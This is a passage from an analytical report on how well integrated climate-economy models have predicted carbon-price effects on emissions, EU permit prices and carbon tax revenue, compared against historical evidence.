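| TIAM-UCL | 5 | 0.225% | 0.051% | 0% | 5% |
| TIAM-ECN | 58 | 0.202% | 0.028% | 0% | 2% |
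| GEMINI | 5 | 0.165% | 0.051% | 0.6% | 22% |
| IMACLIM | 51 | 0.121% | 0.021% | 99.4% | 62% |
| ICES | 6 | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0% | 0% |

IMACLIM is still the most likely model, but the odds favoring it over GEMINI fall from about 180 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Although MUSE's response is almost twice the average in the studies, the model still has a probability of 8% because its own average is so uncertain.

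### How precise is the evidence?

The small standard error of 0.012% comes almost entirely from Metcalf and Stock. They estimate that European carbon taxes cut emissions by a cumulative 4–6%, for a tax of $40 per tonne that covers 30% of emissions. Dividing by 40 gives 0.10–0.15% per dollar, with a midpoint of 0.125%. If that range were a 95% confidence interval, the standard error would be 0.025/1.96, or 0.013%. Both numbers match those in Tol's table, so he may well have derived them this way. But the 4–6% range reads more like a rough estimate than a confidence interval. If so, the true standard error could be much larger.

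Without Metcalf and Stock, the average rises only slightly, to 0.134%, but its standard error grows to 0.030%. IMACLIM's probability then falls to 57% and GEMINI's rises to 37%, even when the models' own errors are ignored. The estimate by Best and colleagues has almost no effect on the result, although it is almost three of its own standard errors above the average.

The models' standard errors are doubtful too. The standard error of an average shrinks as the number of runs grows, so REMIND's 0.045% over 286 runs implies that individual runs typically differ from their average by about 0.76 percentage points, which is more than the average itself. The runs differ in growth, technology and the strictness of policy, so they aren't repeated measurements of one quantity, and a team that submitted a different selection would have a different average. Inverse-variance weights can also produce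 odd results. In Tol's table, the weighted average over all 24 models is 0.009% per dollar, because ICES has by far the smallest standard error and so gets the most weight.

The 24 probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so the method would give some model the highest probability even if every model were wrong. The probabilities are best read as a ranking of the models by their distance from 0.126%. Whether 0.126% is the right benchmark matters more than the width of its error range.

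### Short-run responses and partial taxes

People can drive less next week, but they may not replace a car or a boiler for ten years. By 2030, households and firms in a model run have usually had years to adjust to the carbon price. The study that contributes second most to Tol's average covers 121 countries and estimates both the short-run and the long-run response. A $10 rise in a carbon tax lowers emissions per person by 1.3% at first and by 4.6% once people and firms have fully adjusted. The long-run figure is larger because each year's emissions depend on the previous year's, with a coefficient of about 0.72, so the first-year effect builds up to 1.3/(1 − 0.72), or about 4.6%. Tol's table uses the short-run figure of 0.13% per dollar, which makes the models look too responsive.

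Partial coverage biases the comparison in the same direction. In most model runs the carbon price applies to the whole economy, while the $40 tax in Metcalf and Stock's estimate covers only 30% of emissions, so the average price across all emissions is $12. If their 5% cut is measured against all emissions, the cut per dollar of average price is 5/12, or 0.42%, rather than 5/40, or 0.125%. If it is measured against emissions in the taxed sectors only, little or no correction is needed.

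| Source | Cut per dollar |
|---|---|
| Average used in the 2023 test | 0.126% |
| Metcalf and Stock, per dollar averaged over all emissions | 0.42% |
| Kohlscheen and colleagues, long run | 0.46% |
| Sen and Vollebergh, long run | 0.73% (per euro) |
| Median of the 24 models | 0.37% |

These adjusted estimates are rough, but the median model's response now looks about right, or slightly too weak. IMACLIM, which fitted almost perfectly before the adjustment, would respond less than a third as strongly as it should. A ministry that discarded the other 23 models because of the 2023 test could therefore be left with one of the least accurate.

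The effect of a carbon tax depends as much on which fuels it falls on as on how many emissions it covers. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, cite earlier findings that a 1% rise in a fuel's price lowers its use by 0.31–0.85% in the long run. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of CO2, so a tax of $10 per tonne of CO2 adds 2.3 cents to the price. If petrol costs $1.50 a litre, the price rises by 1.5% and use falls by 0.5–1.3%. Burning a tonne of coal releases roughly 2.4 tonnes of CO2, so the same tax adds $24. If coal costs $100 a tonne, the price rises by 24% and use falls by 7–20%.

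European carbon taxes fall mostly on transport and heating fuels, because the permit market covers power stations. Metcalf and Stock argue that a broad American carbon tax would cut emissions more than the European taxes have, since those taxes leave out the sectors where cuts are cheapest. A model that applies a carbon price to coal-fired electricity should therefore show a stronger response per dollar than their study found, even if it represents drivers' responses perfectly.

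Rafaty and colleagues avoid the coverage problem by using emissions-weighted prices for five sectors in 39 countries. They estimate the effect on the growth of emissions, not on their level. According to their abstract, each dollar of average carbon price lowers annual growth by 0.05%. If that effect lasted ten years, emissions would be about 0.5% lower per dollar, a larger effect than in the median model. This accumulation would also explain why they think a price above $110 on nearly all emissions could meet the Paris targets, although $110 would cut emissions by only 14% at Tol's average rate.

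Their figures are inconsistent, though. The introduction gives 0.07% instead of 0.05%. For a further $1 increase once a carbon price exists, the introduction gives an effect of 0.16%, while the abstract gives 0.01%. Tol's figure of 0.110% matches none of these. Its standard error of 1.779% is so large that the figure has no influence on his average, but he counts the study as one of three that agree on about 0.1%.

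### High prices, foresight and other policies

The 2023 comparison also uses model runs and studies with very different carbon prices. The runs include strict climate targets, with 2030 prices of around $100 or more, while most prices in the studies were far lower. Higher prices usually cut emissions less per dollar, as on the DICE cost curve. Even if a $300 price eliminated all emissions, it would cut them by only 0.33% per dollar. At that price, a model can exceed this rate only if it also removes CO2 from the air.

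This difference makes the models look less responsive than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of the biases from time and coverage. It may also explain much of IMACLIM's good fit. One of its strict scenarios has a carbon price of $300 in 2030. On a cost curve shaped like the one in DICE, the cut in emissions per dollar is 2.8 times as large at $20 as at $300. If IMACLIM's average came from runs at $300 and its curve had that shape, its response at $20 would be about 0.33% per dollar, close to the median of the other models. Tol's chart of IMACLIM in 2050 also suggests a curve of this kind, since the price rises slowly until emissions have halved and steeply after that.

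Rafaty and colleagues give a reason to make this correction smaller. They found no sign of a curve in their data, and they cite other research in which the cost of cutting each additional tonne rises almost in a straight line while carbon prices are low. That supports comparing a price of $10 with one of $40, but it is weak evidence about a price of $300. It does not support Tol's rough calculation that a price of $792 would eliminate all emissions, which assumes a straight line down to zero.

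Emissions in the models look more responsive to carbon prices because of investors' foresight. All the models assume some foresight, and many assume that investors know every future price. If the carbon price will be $50 in 2030 and $200 in 2040, an investor in such a model won't build a coal plant in 2028. Dividing the 2030 emissions cut by $50 then attributes an effect of the $200 price to the $50 price. Real investors faced mostly low prices, which governments sometimes withdrew, as Australia did two years after introducing its carbon tax. If a future government credibly promised rising prices, the response could be closer to the one in the models.

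Other policies can bias the comparison in either direction. A country that taxes carbon often subsidises wind farms too, and a study that can't separate the two will attribute some of the subsidies' emission cuts to the tax. This overstates the response to the tax and makes the models look more accurate than they are. But fuel duties and efficiency standards may already have produced the cheap cuts before a carbon tax begins, leaving fewer for the tax to produce than in a model run whose baseline has no policies.

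In 2024 Annika Stechemesser and colleagues looked for sudden large falls in emissions in 41 countries. They found 63 and compared their timing with a record of about 1,500 policies. Most of the falls followed a combination of policies, although taxes worked alone more often than other instruments did. This method misses small taxes that work gradually, so it can't show how much emissions fall on average per dollar of tax. The results do suggest that many of the largest cuts can't be attributed entirely to a carbon price.

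None of these biases has been measured well. Time, coverage and foresight all make the models look too responsive, while high prices in the runs make them look less so. Adjusting for time and coverage alone is enough to close the gap between the median model and the evidence, so the 2023 test doesn't establish that models in general overestimate the response. It does show that at least one model is wrong, because no plausible correction would reconcile both COFFEE and ICES with the same record.

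### What introducing a carbon price does

Most studies of past carbon prices test whether emissions fell after a government introduced a scheme, compared with similar places or firms without one. They don't estimate how much emissions change per dollar of carbon price. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 483 estimates of schemes' effects from 80 evaluations of 21 schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the scheme, and the reductions were statistically significant for 17 of the 21.

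That average is probably too high. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study gets one only if its estimate happens to be large. Keeping only the roughly 30% of estimates with enough statistical power lowers the average to 6.8%. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias from their design, but leaving those out hardly changed the average.

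A widely cited 2021 review by Jessica Green concluded that carbon pricing mostly reduces emissions by only 0–2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues criticise her for having no clear method of combining studies, and describe their own effects as substantially larger. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Green's figure is annual, while theirs measures a constant gap between emissions with and without the policy that opens when the scheme starts. If emissions fell by an extra 1% a year, they would be 6.8% below the no-policy level after seven years, the same as the corrected average. Comparing the two figures therefore requires knowing how long each policy had run.

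It is tempting to divide these effects by the carbon price to get the response per dollar, as in the last column here.

| Scheme | Average price (2010 dollars) | Cut after introduction | Cut divided by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Chinese pilot markets | Under 8 | 13.1% | Over 1.6% |
| EU permit market | 20 | 7.3% | 0.37% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | 18 | 5.4% | 0.30% |
| North-eastern American permit market | 3 | 21% | 7% |

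The American figure shows why this doesn't work, since at 7% per dollar, a price of $15 would eliminate every power station's emissions. The market opened as the shale boom was making natural gas cheap. Power companies in the participating states cut emissions much more than those elsewhere, but it's hard to believe that a price of $3 per tonne was the main reason.

China's large effect has other likely causes. Emissions cuts are cheaper there than in Europe, and fuel taxes are lower, so fewer of the cheap cuts had already been made. Evidence from Guangdong province also suggests that firms cut emissions partly because the new carbon market showed that the government was serious about climate policy. This effect occurs only once, when the market starts, and doubling the price wouldn't double it.

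The European and Canadian ratios happen to be close to the median model, which mildly supports the models. But both ratios include any signalling effect, and they apply to the emissions each scheme covers, not to a whole economy.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues did not find that schemes with higher carbon prices cut emissions more. They ran thousands of regressions with different combinations of possible explanations, and gave the carbon price only a 9% probability of belonging among them. When they left out the variables that identified each scheme, price did seem to matter, but higher prices went with smaller cuts.

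This doesn't mean prices have no effect. In their data, 91% of the variation in price is between schemes and only 9% is within a scheme over time, so comparing schemes mainly picks up other differences between places such as China and Europe. Isolating the effect of the price requires a scheme whose price changed a lot, but prices barely moved for most of the period. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found only nine studies that estimated a response to the level of the price, four of them about British Columbia. Fewer than ten of all the studies they reviewed covered schemes with average prices above $30, so there is hardly any direct evidence about the effect of prices as high as strict climate targets require.

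Later reviews partly repeat the same evidence. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports the same 10.4% from the same 80 evaluations. It also cites a finding that annual emissions growth is 2 percentage points lower in countries with carbon pricing. Over ten years, that difference would leave emissions 18% lower. This is well above the average effect in the meta-analysis, so either the slower growth doesn't last or other differences between the countries explain part of it.

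### Evidence from prices that changed

*Dual CO2 mitigations with diminishing margins*, a 2026 study, follows individual power-generating units in China's national permit market. The market gives each unit permits based on its output and a benchmark for emissions per unit of output, without capping total emissions. A unit that emits more than its benchmark allows runs short and has to buy more permits. The study finds that units short of permits lowered their emissions by about 3.5% on average, and their emissions per unit of output by 0.8%. The response was limited at first and grew stronger after 2023, as permit prices rose. Regulators were tightening the benchmarks at the same time, so the study can't attribute all of the increase to the price.

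Sweden has a longer record and a higher carbon price. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026) reports Julius Andersson's estimate that Sweden's carbon tax, together with value-added tax on fuel, lowered transport emissions by 11%. He also found that drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the price of fuel. Some of the British Columbian studies reached a similar conclusion. This may be because drivers expect a tax to last but know that the oil price could soon fall again.

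If this holds more generally, a model that treats a carbon tax like any other rise in fuel prices will underestimate its effect, the opposite of what Tol found. The petrol calculation above would then give a cut of up to 4% for a $10 tax instead of 0.5–1.3%. But the evidence comes from motorists in a few rich places, and power companies probably care less than motorists about whether a higher fuel cost comes from a tax or the market.

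A better test would simulate a real tax in a model and compare the results with data from the same place and years. Rafaty and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Carbone and colleagues that did this for British Columbia's carbon tax. The tax's effects in a large economic model were close in direction and size to those estimated statistically from the data. The study looked mainly at employment, but the same method would work for emissions.

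IAM teams already have most of the tools they need to test their models against past carbon prices. Harmsen (2021) describes standard indicators for 17 IAMs, including how much each model cuts emissions relative to its baseline and how slowly it responds. So far, teams have used these indicators only to compare models with one another. If they ran the models with Sweden's carbon tax from 1991 onward, applied only to the fuels it covered, they could compare the results with Swedish emissions year by year, without differences in price, coverage or time to adjust distorting the comparison.

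## Have carbon prices and carbon tax revenues come out where models put them?

Europe's permit market is the best check on projected carbon prices, because modellers published price projections for both targets it has served, the Kyoto target for 2008–2012 and the EU's own target for 2020. Most of those projections were too high, largely because Europe had fewer emissions to cut than the modellers expected. Comparing projected and actual carbon revenue is a weaker test, because errors in price and emissions can offset each other.

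### The price of meeting the Kyoto target

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the fifteen countries then in the EU promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 8% below the 1990 level. *Carbon Emissions and The Kyoto Commitment in the European Union* (Viguier, Babiker and Reilly, 2001) estimated the cost with EPPA, a model of the world economy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. EPPA's baseline projected that the EU's CO2 emissions in 2010 would be 14% above the 1990 level, so meeting the target meant cutting them by about a fifth.

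The study compared EPPA with GTEM, an Australian model of the same kind, and with POLES and PRIMES, which cover only the energy system. Its prices are per tonne of carbon, and the IPCC's *Policy studies for Europe* restates them per tonne of CO2.

| Model | Projected EU price for 2010 (1995 dollars per tonne of carbon) | Same price (2000 dollars per tonne of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMES | 135 | 40 |
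| GTEM | 155 | 46 |
| EPPA | 159 | 47 |
| POLES | 188 | 56 |

For about two years from early 2009, permits traded steadily at around €15, or roughly $16 in 2000 dollars. Even the lowest projection was two and a half times that price.

The four prices differ less than the models that produced them. Projected economic growth was faster in EPPA than in the other models, so more emissions had to be cut, but cutting them was cheaper than in POLES or PRIMES. These differences partly offset each other, and EPPA's price was between those of the two energy models.

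The baseline was a large part of the problem. According to the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010), EU emissions were 7% below the 1990 level in 2005 and 10% below in 2008, and the recession then took them to about 14% below. These figures exaggerate EPPA's error somewhat, because they cover all greenhouse gases and 27 countries, including eastern European ones whose heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, and because they include the effect of policies that the baseline left out. But if a model's baseline rises by 14%, a target of −8% will be expensive to meet in that model, however accurate its technology costs are.

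Projected prices also depended on credits. The Kyoto rules let firms cover some of their emissions by buying credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, mostly in developing countries. The IPCC describes a 2003 study in which the POLES model gave a permit price of $26, or less than $5 if Europe's permit market faced no competition from other buyers of credits. An earlier study with the same model had given about $50 for the same target.

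By mid-2013 permits did cost less than €5. The United States had stayed out of Kyoto and credits had become very cheap, so conditions resembled those in the run with the lowest permit price. This is modest evidence for POLES, because the runs covered such a wide range of prices that one was likely to come close.

### The EU's target for 2020

In 2008 the EU decided to cut emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020 and to get 20% of its energy from renewables. *The EU 20/20/2020 targets* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Tol, 2009) compared the cost in PACE, DART and Gemini-E3, three general equilibrium models, which calculate the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Gemini-E3 is a version of the GEMINI model in Tol's efficacy test. The table shows results for the cheapest policy, a single carbon price on all emissions with no renewables target.

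| Source of estimate | Cut needed from baseline | Carbon price in 2020 (€ per tonne of CO2) | Welfare loss in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 23% | 36 | 0.45% |
| Gemini-E3 | 26% | 72 | 0.67% |
| DART | 33% | 68 | 1.98% |
| European Commission | 19% | 49 | 0.50% |

Permits sold for an average of €24.61 at Germany's auctions in 2020, according to *Emissions trading 2021*, published by the country's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). They had been much cheaper for most of the preceding years. In the data behind the chart *European Allowance prices*, weekly prices averaged €12.92 from April 2008 to February 2021, and half were below about €10.

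All four projections in the table were too high, but they were for a different policy from the one adopted. The real permit market covered only power stations, heavy industry and, later, flights within Europe, while national governments dealt with everything else. The renewables target also reduced some emissions. Böhringer and colleagues modelled this combination too. Adding the renewables target to a split market lowered the permit price by 37% in PACE, 33% in DART and 1% in Gemini-E3. In PACE and DART, splitting the market had already pushed the permit price below the single price in the table. The permit price under the combined policy must therefore have been below about €23 in PACE and €46 in DART, while in Gemini-E3 it was about €71.

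On this fairer comparison, PACE's price was about right, though partly by luck, because the EU later changed the rules. Since 2019 a reserve has withdrawn surplus permits from the market, and in its first year it cut auctions by almost 400 million permits. Without this reform the 2020 price would probably have been lower, and PACE's price might have looked too high.

Nobody can check the welfare losses in the same way. These models define them as the extra income that would compensate consumers for the policy, which no statistical office measures. The losses are also small, at 0.06 to 0.25 percentage points of growth a year over the policy's eight years. The debt crisis at the start of that period and the pandemic at the end each changed European incomes by far more.

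A permit price can be low even when the policy is costly, so we can't infer from the low permit price that the policy was cheap. In DART, with a single carbon price, adding the renewables target lowered that price by 22% but caused a further welfare loss of 1.35%.

### Cheap cuts or a loose cap?

If emissions fall in proportion to the carbon price, the permit price is the percentage cut that the cap requires divided by the efficacy, which is the percentage cut per dollar of carbon price. Suppose a country's baseline is 100 million tonnes, the cap is 80 million, and the efficacy is 0.5% per dollar. The cap requires a 20% cut, so permits cost $40.

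If a recession lowers the baseline to 90 million tonnes, the required cut shrinks to 11% and the permit price to $22. If instead the baseline stays at 100 million tonnes but clean technology improves, so that each dollar cuts emissions by 0.9%, the permit price is also $22. Emissions are 80 million tonnes in both cases, so a researcher needs an estimate of the baseline, as well as the price and emissions, to tell which one happened.

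If the baseline falls below the cap, permits become worthless unless firms can save them for later. This happened in Europe in 2007, at the end of a trial period whose permits expired. Since 2008, firms have been able to save permits, so a surplus now lowers the price without reducing it to zero.

The distinction matters for the dispute over how strongly emissions respond to carbon prices. In EPPA, a 20% cut in European emissions required a price of $160 per tonne of carbon, or about $44 per tonne of CO2, which implies that each dollar per tonne of CO2 cuts emissions by about 0.46%. If each dollar cut them by only 0.126%, Tol's average of past studies, the same cut would have required $159 per tonne of CO2. Actual prices should then have been far above the projections, but they were far below. Either emissions are easier to cut than those studies imply, or Europe needed few further reductions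 to reach the 20% cut.

### What brought the price down

Retrospective studies support the second explanation. *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes* estimates that emissions in the permit market's early years totalled about 1.1 billion tonnes less than under business as usual. It attributes about 500 million tonnes of the reduction to renewables, 300 million to the economic downturn, and 100–200 million to more efficient energy use. CDC Climat Recherche's *Tendances Carbone* estimates that the permit price itself cut emissions by about 200 million tonnes, through switching from coal to gas. It also reports that firms used 1,048 million tonnes of imported credits between 2008 and 2012.

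Apart from the switch to gas, all of these reduced firms' need to cut emissions in response to the permit price.

| Factor | Million tonnes of CO2 | Share of total | In the 2001 Kyoto projections? | In the Commission's 2008 projection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported credits | 1,048 | 52% | No | Yes |
| Renewables | 500 | 25% | Largely not | Yes |
| Economic downturn | 300 | 15% | No | No |
| Energy efficiency | 100–200 | 8% | In part | In part |

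These factors add up to about 2 billion tonnes. EPPA's baseline for 2010 was 3.8 billion tonnes of CO2, and the EU would have had to cut 20% of that. The permit market covered roughly half of emissions, so its share of the cuts over five years would have been about 1.9 billion tonnes. The comparison is rough, since the periods, countries and baselines don't quite match, but it suggests that errors in the models' cost curves explain little of the gap. Firms had to make so few cuts that the market hardly tested the curves, so this doesn't show that they were right.

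The causes are different when the price is compared with the Commission's own projection. In 2008 its analysts projected a permit price of €32 in 2020, allowing for renewables and the maximum use of credits. By 2010 they had lowered their projection to €16. They had cut expected growth for 2005–2020 from 2.4% to 1.7% a year, which makes the 2020 economy about 10% smaller, and raised the expected oil price from $66 to $88 a barrel. These changes may have had a larger effect than the fall in the projected price suggests, because the second projection, unlike the first, did not need imported credits.

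In this revision, modellers corrected an old projection's inputs and published both results, which is rare. The actual 2020 price of €24.61 is roughly €21 in 2008 money, so the first projection was about €11 too high and the second about €5 too low. The reserve could easily explain the second error.

In *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, Koch, Fuss and colleagues tested for the same causes using monthly data on permit prices from January 2008 to October 2013. Business confidence, fuel prices, wind and solar output, hydropower and the supply of credits together explained only about 10% of the variation in price changes. Business confidence accounted for about 40% of that explained share and wind and solar power for 23%, while credits had a tiny effect.

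Their estimates imply that doubling wind and solar output lowers the permit price by 7–9%. They contrast this with a simulation by other researchers in which renewables lowered the price by €46 in 2008 and by more than €100 in 2010. The simulated figures seem implausible as estimates of how support for renewables affected the market, because regulators knew about the renewables target when they set the cap and would presumably have allowed more permits without the target.

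Credits make up the largest share of the tonnes counted but explain little of the price movements. Both results can hold because traders react to news. If they already expect a billion tonnes of credits, the price is low from the start and doesn't fall again when the credits arrive. Koch and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and they also warn that they had data only on credits issued, not on credits used. Their 10% is the share of monthly price fluctuations explained by the recession, renewables and credits, so it doesn't show that these factors were irrelevant to 90% of the fall from nearly €30 to under €5.

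When Koch and colleagues added the dates of eight policy announcements, the explained share rose to 44%, though adding eight well-chosen months out of 70 will improve almost any fit. Prices fell when the Commission proposed to delay permit auctions, even though a delay should have made permits scarcer. Koch and colleagues suspect that traders did not believe the reforms would work.

Firms can save permits for later years, so a firm that expected a price of €16 in 2020 and wanted a return of 5% a year should have been willing to pay about €11 in 2013. The market price was less than half of that. Models in which investors know all future policy can't reproduce a price that low, and this is probably the clearest model error in the European record.

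### What revenue can test

Carbon revenue is the price multiplied by the emissions that pay it:

R = p × E

The government sets the price under a carbon tax, so revenue mainly tests a model's projection of emissions. When the government instead caps emissions and auctions permits, it sets the number for sale, and revenue mainly tests the projected price. Germany auctioned about 107 million permits at €24.61 in 2020, raising €2.6 billion, and 101 million at €52.50 in 2021, raising €5.3 billion. A forecast that used the exact number of permits for 2021 but kept the 2020 price would have predicted less than half the actual revenue.

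Revenue is the carbon price times the quantity of emissions charged, so when both are uncertain, their errors can cancel. A price of $40 a tonne on 60 million tonnes raises $2.4 billion, the same as $30 a tonne on 80 million tonnes. In European auctions, the average price rose from about €16 in 2018 to €24 in 2019, but governments sold far fewer permits in the second year, so revenue was about €14 billion in both years. A forecast that missed both changes would have been almost exactly right about revenue.

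A higher carbon price also shrinks the emissions it applies to. If E0 is emissions without the tax and e is the efficacy, a straight-line response gives

R = p × E0 × (1 − e × p)

Revenue rises with the price until it peaks at E0/(4e), when p = 1/(2e) and the tax has halved emissions. It then falls to zero at p = 1/e.

| Efficacy | Price at which revenue peaks | Largest revenue per tonne of baseline emissions | Revenue per tonne of baseline emissions at $21 |
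|---|---|---|---|
| 0.126% (average of past studies) | $397 | $198 | $20.40 |
| 0.597% (average of 24 models) | $84 | $42 | $18.40 |
| 4.883% (COFFEE) | $10 | $5 | $0 |

The average for the models is high partly because of COFFEE. At their median efficacy of 0.37%, revenue would peak at about $135.

The last column shows that today's revenue is a weak test of the models. At $21, the current world average price, an efficacy of 0.597% gives only 10% less revenue than one of 0.126%. Free permits and exemptions change revenue by much more. Only a model as extreme as COFFEE, in which a $21 price leaves no emissions to tax, would clearly fail.

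Sweden allows a test at a higher price. Its carbon tax was around $130 per tonne in 2021 and raised between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. That is the revenue from taxing 15–19 million tonnes at the full rate, roughly a third or more of the country's emissions. If the cut in emissions is proportional to the tax, 0.126% per dollar implies a 16% cut at $130, and 0.597% per dollar implies 78%. Sweden's total emissions have fallen by only about a third since 1990 from all causes, so the 78% figure can't be right for Sweden.

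However, the error may lie in the straight-line extrapolation rather than in the models. On the DICE cost curve for 2050, a carbon price of $10 cuts emissions by 0.85% per dollar. If that rate held at higher prices, revenue would peak at $59. On the DICE curve, it peaks at about $237, when emissions have fallen by 62%. Straight-line extrapolation from low prices therefore predicts that carbon revenue will run out too early. If the real response flattens in the same way, the figure of $397 is also too low.

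### Receipts against official forecasts

British Columbia's carbon tax allows a clean comparison of forecast and actual revenue because its rate followed the announced schedule, starting at C$10 per tonne in 2008 and rising by C$5 a year. The provincial budget forecast revenue of about C$1.85 billion over the first three years, and the tax raised about C$1.6 billion. Since the rate was as planned, taxed emissions must have been roughly 14% lower than the treasury expected. The recession is the most likely main cause. Drivers and firms may also have responded more strongly than the treasury assumed, but studies estimate that the tax reduced emissions by about 5%, which is too little to explain the whole shortfall.

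In European auctions, the price was the uncertain part of revenue. When the European Commission halved its price projection in 2010, it warned that auction revenue could halve too. It also projected that withholding 1.4 billion permits, about 15% of those due for auction between 2013 and 2020, would raise revenue by around a third. For that to happen, the price would have to rise by about 57%.

The EU later withheld permits, and revenue rose. Receipts more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, as traders bought in anticipation of the reserve. The European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2020) gives receipts of over €14 billion for 2019 and €7.9 billion for the first half of 2020, despite a brief fall in the price when the pandemic began. The 2010 projection was right that revenue would rise, but the size of the increase it projected is harder to judge,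 because the reserve removed permits on a different timetable and the EU tightened other rules at the same time.

World revenue from carbon pricing grew from below $30 billion in 2016 to more than $107 billion in 2025, according to the World Bank. The average price doubled over that decade, so the rest of the growth must have come from governments charging for more emissions, through new schemes and fewer free permits. H2 Bulletin reports that permit markets raise over $80 billion and carbon taxes $27 billion. The total is only about 0.1% of world GDP.

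### Revenue when emissions approach zero

IAM runs with strict climate targets contain far larger sums. Tol calculated carbon revenue in 2050, based on gross emissions, for the twelve models in the IPCC's database with runs that cut CO2 emissions by at least 95%. The table also shows what governments or firms would have to pay for the CO2 captured and stored in these runs. The last column here is the difference between the revenue and these payments.

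| Model | Carbon price in 2050 ($ per tonne) | Revenue (% of GDP) | Payments for CO2 removal (% of GDP) | Difference (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GEM-E3 | 385 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| AIM | 119 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| REMIND | 537 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| IMAGE | 586 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| MESSAGE | 823 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| WITCH | 1,204 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| IMACLIM | 913 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
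| POLES | 4,601 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| GRAPE | 1,196 | 20.6 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| GCAM | 1,720 | −4.2 | 0.3 | −4.5 |
| DNE21 | 977 | 301.2 | 230.1 | 71.1 |

Tol discards COFFEE and DNE21 as outliers and gives a range of 1–17% of GDP, which also excludes GRAPE at 20.6%. GCAM's figure is negative, so it presumably comes from net emissions, since gross emissions can't be negative.

Dividing carbon tax revenue by the carbon price gives the taxed emissions, which shows that some of these numbers are errors. If world GDP is $200 trillion in 2050, DNE21's revenue implies about 600 billion tonnes of CO2, sixteen times today's fossil emissions. The problem with COFFEE's figures is less obvious, but raising 0.2% of GDP at a price of $3 would also require taxing about 130 billion tonnes. Tol hopes that the DNE21 result is a reporting error, and the COFFEE result probably is one too.

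His central figure of 7% of GDP comes from IMACLIM, which he considers the most credible model because it did best in his efficacy test. That test is open to serious doubt, so the choice of IMACLIM is too. The median of the nine models without obvious errors is 4.8%. Even their lowest figure, about 1%, is more than ten times the present share.

All taxes together raised about 14% of world GDP in 2019. Tol writes that the carbon tax revenue in IMACLIM could replace half of them, but in that model payments for removing CO2 would use up nearly all the money. He also concludes that the carbon tax needed for the Paris targets would raise more than all other taxes combined. Among his usable figures for 2050, only those from POLES and GRAPE support this.

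He also calculates a "Leviathan tax", the carbon tax that could replace every other tax if emissions did not respond to it. It equals total tax revenue divided by emissions, and the world average is $242 per tonne. If emissions instead fall linearly, by 0.126% of baseline for each dollar of tax, a carbon tax can raise at most $198 per tonne of baseline emissions, so no rate could replace the world's other taxes.

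A single IMACLIM run shows how carbon revenue would rise and then shrink. The last column divides revenue by the price.

| Year | Carbon price ($ per tonne) | Revenue (% of GDP) | Payments for CO2 removal (% of GDP) | Taxed emissions (tonnes per $1,000 of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 300 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 2040 | 1,298 | 19 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 2050 | 2,253 | 4 | 15 | 0.02 |

Finance ministries would first have to introduce a new tax larger than most of their existing ones, then replace it within a decade while paying out 15% of GDP for carbon removal. Tol calls this two tax revolutions. He notes that tax reforms worth 1% of GDP happen regularly, whereas changes this large have no precedent, and that a modest fuel tax set off the *gilets jaunes* protests in France in 2018. This run compares especially badly with the record, since carbon revenue would have to grow about a hundredfold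 between 2025 and 2030. But the run describes what a strict target would require, so governments' failure to follow it is weak evidence about the model's economics.

The burden also falls quickly as the target loosens, because this lowers the carbon price a lot but raises emissions only moderately.

### Free permits and lost fuel duty

Multiplying the carbon price by emissions gives the value of all emissions, but governments often collect much less. In the first two phases of the EU market, from 2005 to 2012, governments gave away about 97% of permits. The permits were worth more than €30 billion in some of those years. A model using this method would have projected some thirty times too much revenue, even with the right price and emissions. Governments began to auction roughly half of the permits in 2013.

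Free permits also raise no money to lower other taxes. A model run in which carbon revenue pays for income tax cuts will therefore overstate how well a scheme with free permits can perform. Exemptions reduce revenue too.

Carbon taxes also reduce income from existing fuel duties. If fuel already carries a duty of t dollars per tonne of CO2, the treasury loses t on every tonne that the carbon tax removes:

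net revenue = p × E0 × (1 − e × p) − t × e × p × E0

With a fuel duty of t, carbon tax revenue peaks at a lower price, p = 1/(2e) − t/2. At an efficacy of 0.126%, a duty of $200, about the level on European road fuel, lowers the peak from $397 to $297. At the models' average efficacy of 0.597%, the formula gives a negative price, so any carbon tax on that fuel would lose the treasury money. Motorists respond less strongly than the models' average, so a carbon tax on petrol should still raise revenue. But once drivers switch to electric cars, the treasury loses both the carbon tax and the duty.

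Readers can seldom calculate these effects from IAM results. Tol points out that many of the models have no detailed representation of taxes and public spending, and he found none that reports its fiscal system. This affects cost estimates as well as revenue estimates, because taxes discourage work and investment more as their rates rise and the activity they apply to shrinks, and both happen to a carbon tax as emissions approach zero. A model without other taxes leaves out this cost, and a ministry that uses its revenue figures has to estimate free permits, exemptions and lost fuel duty for itself.
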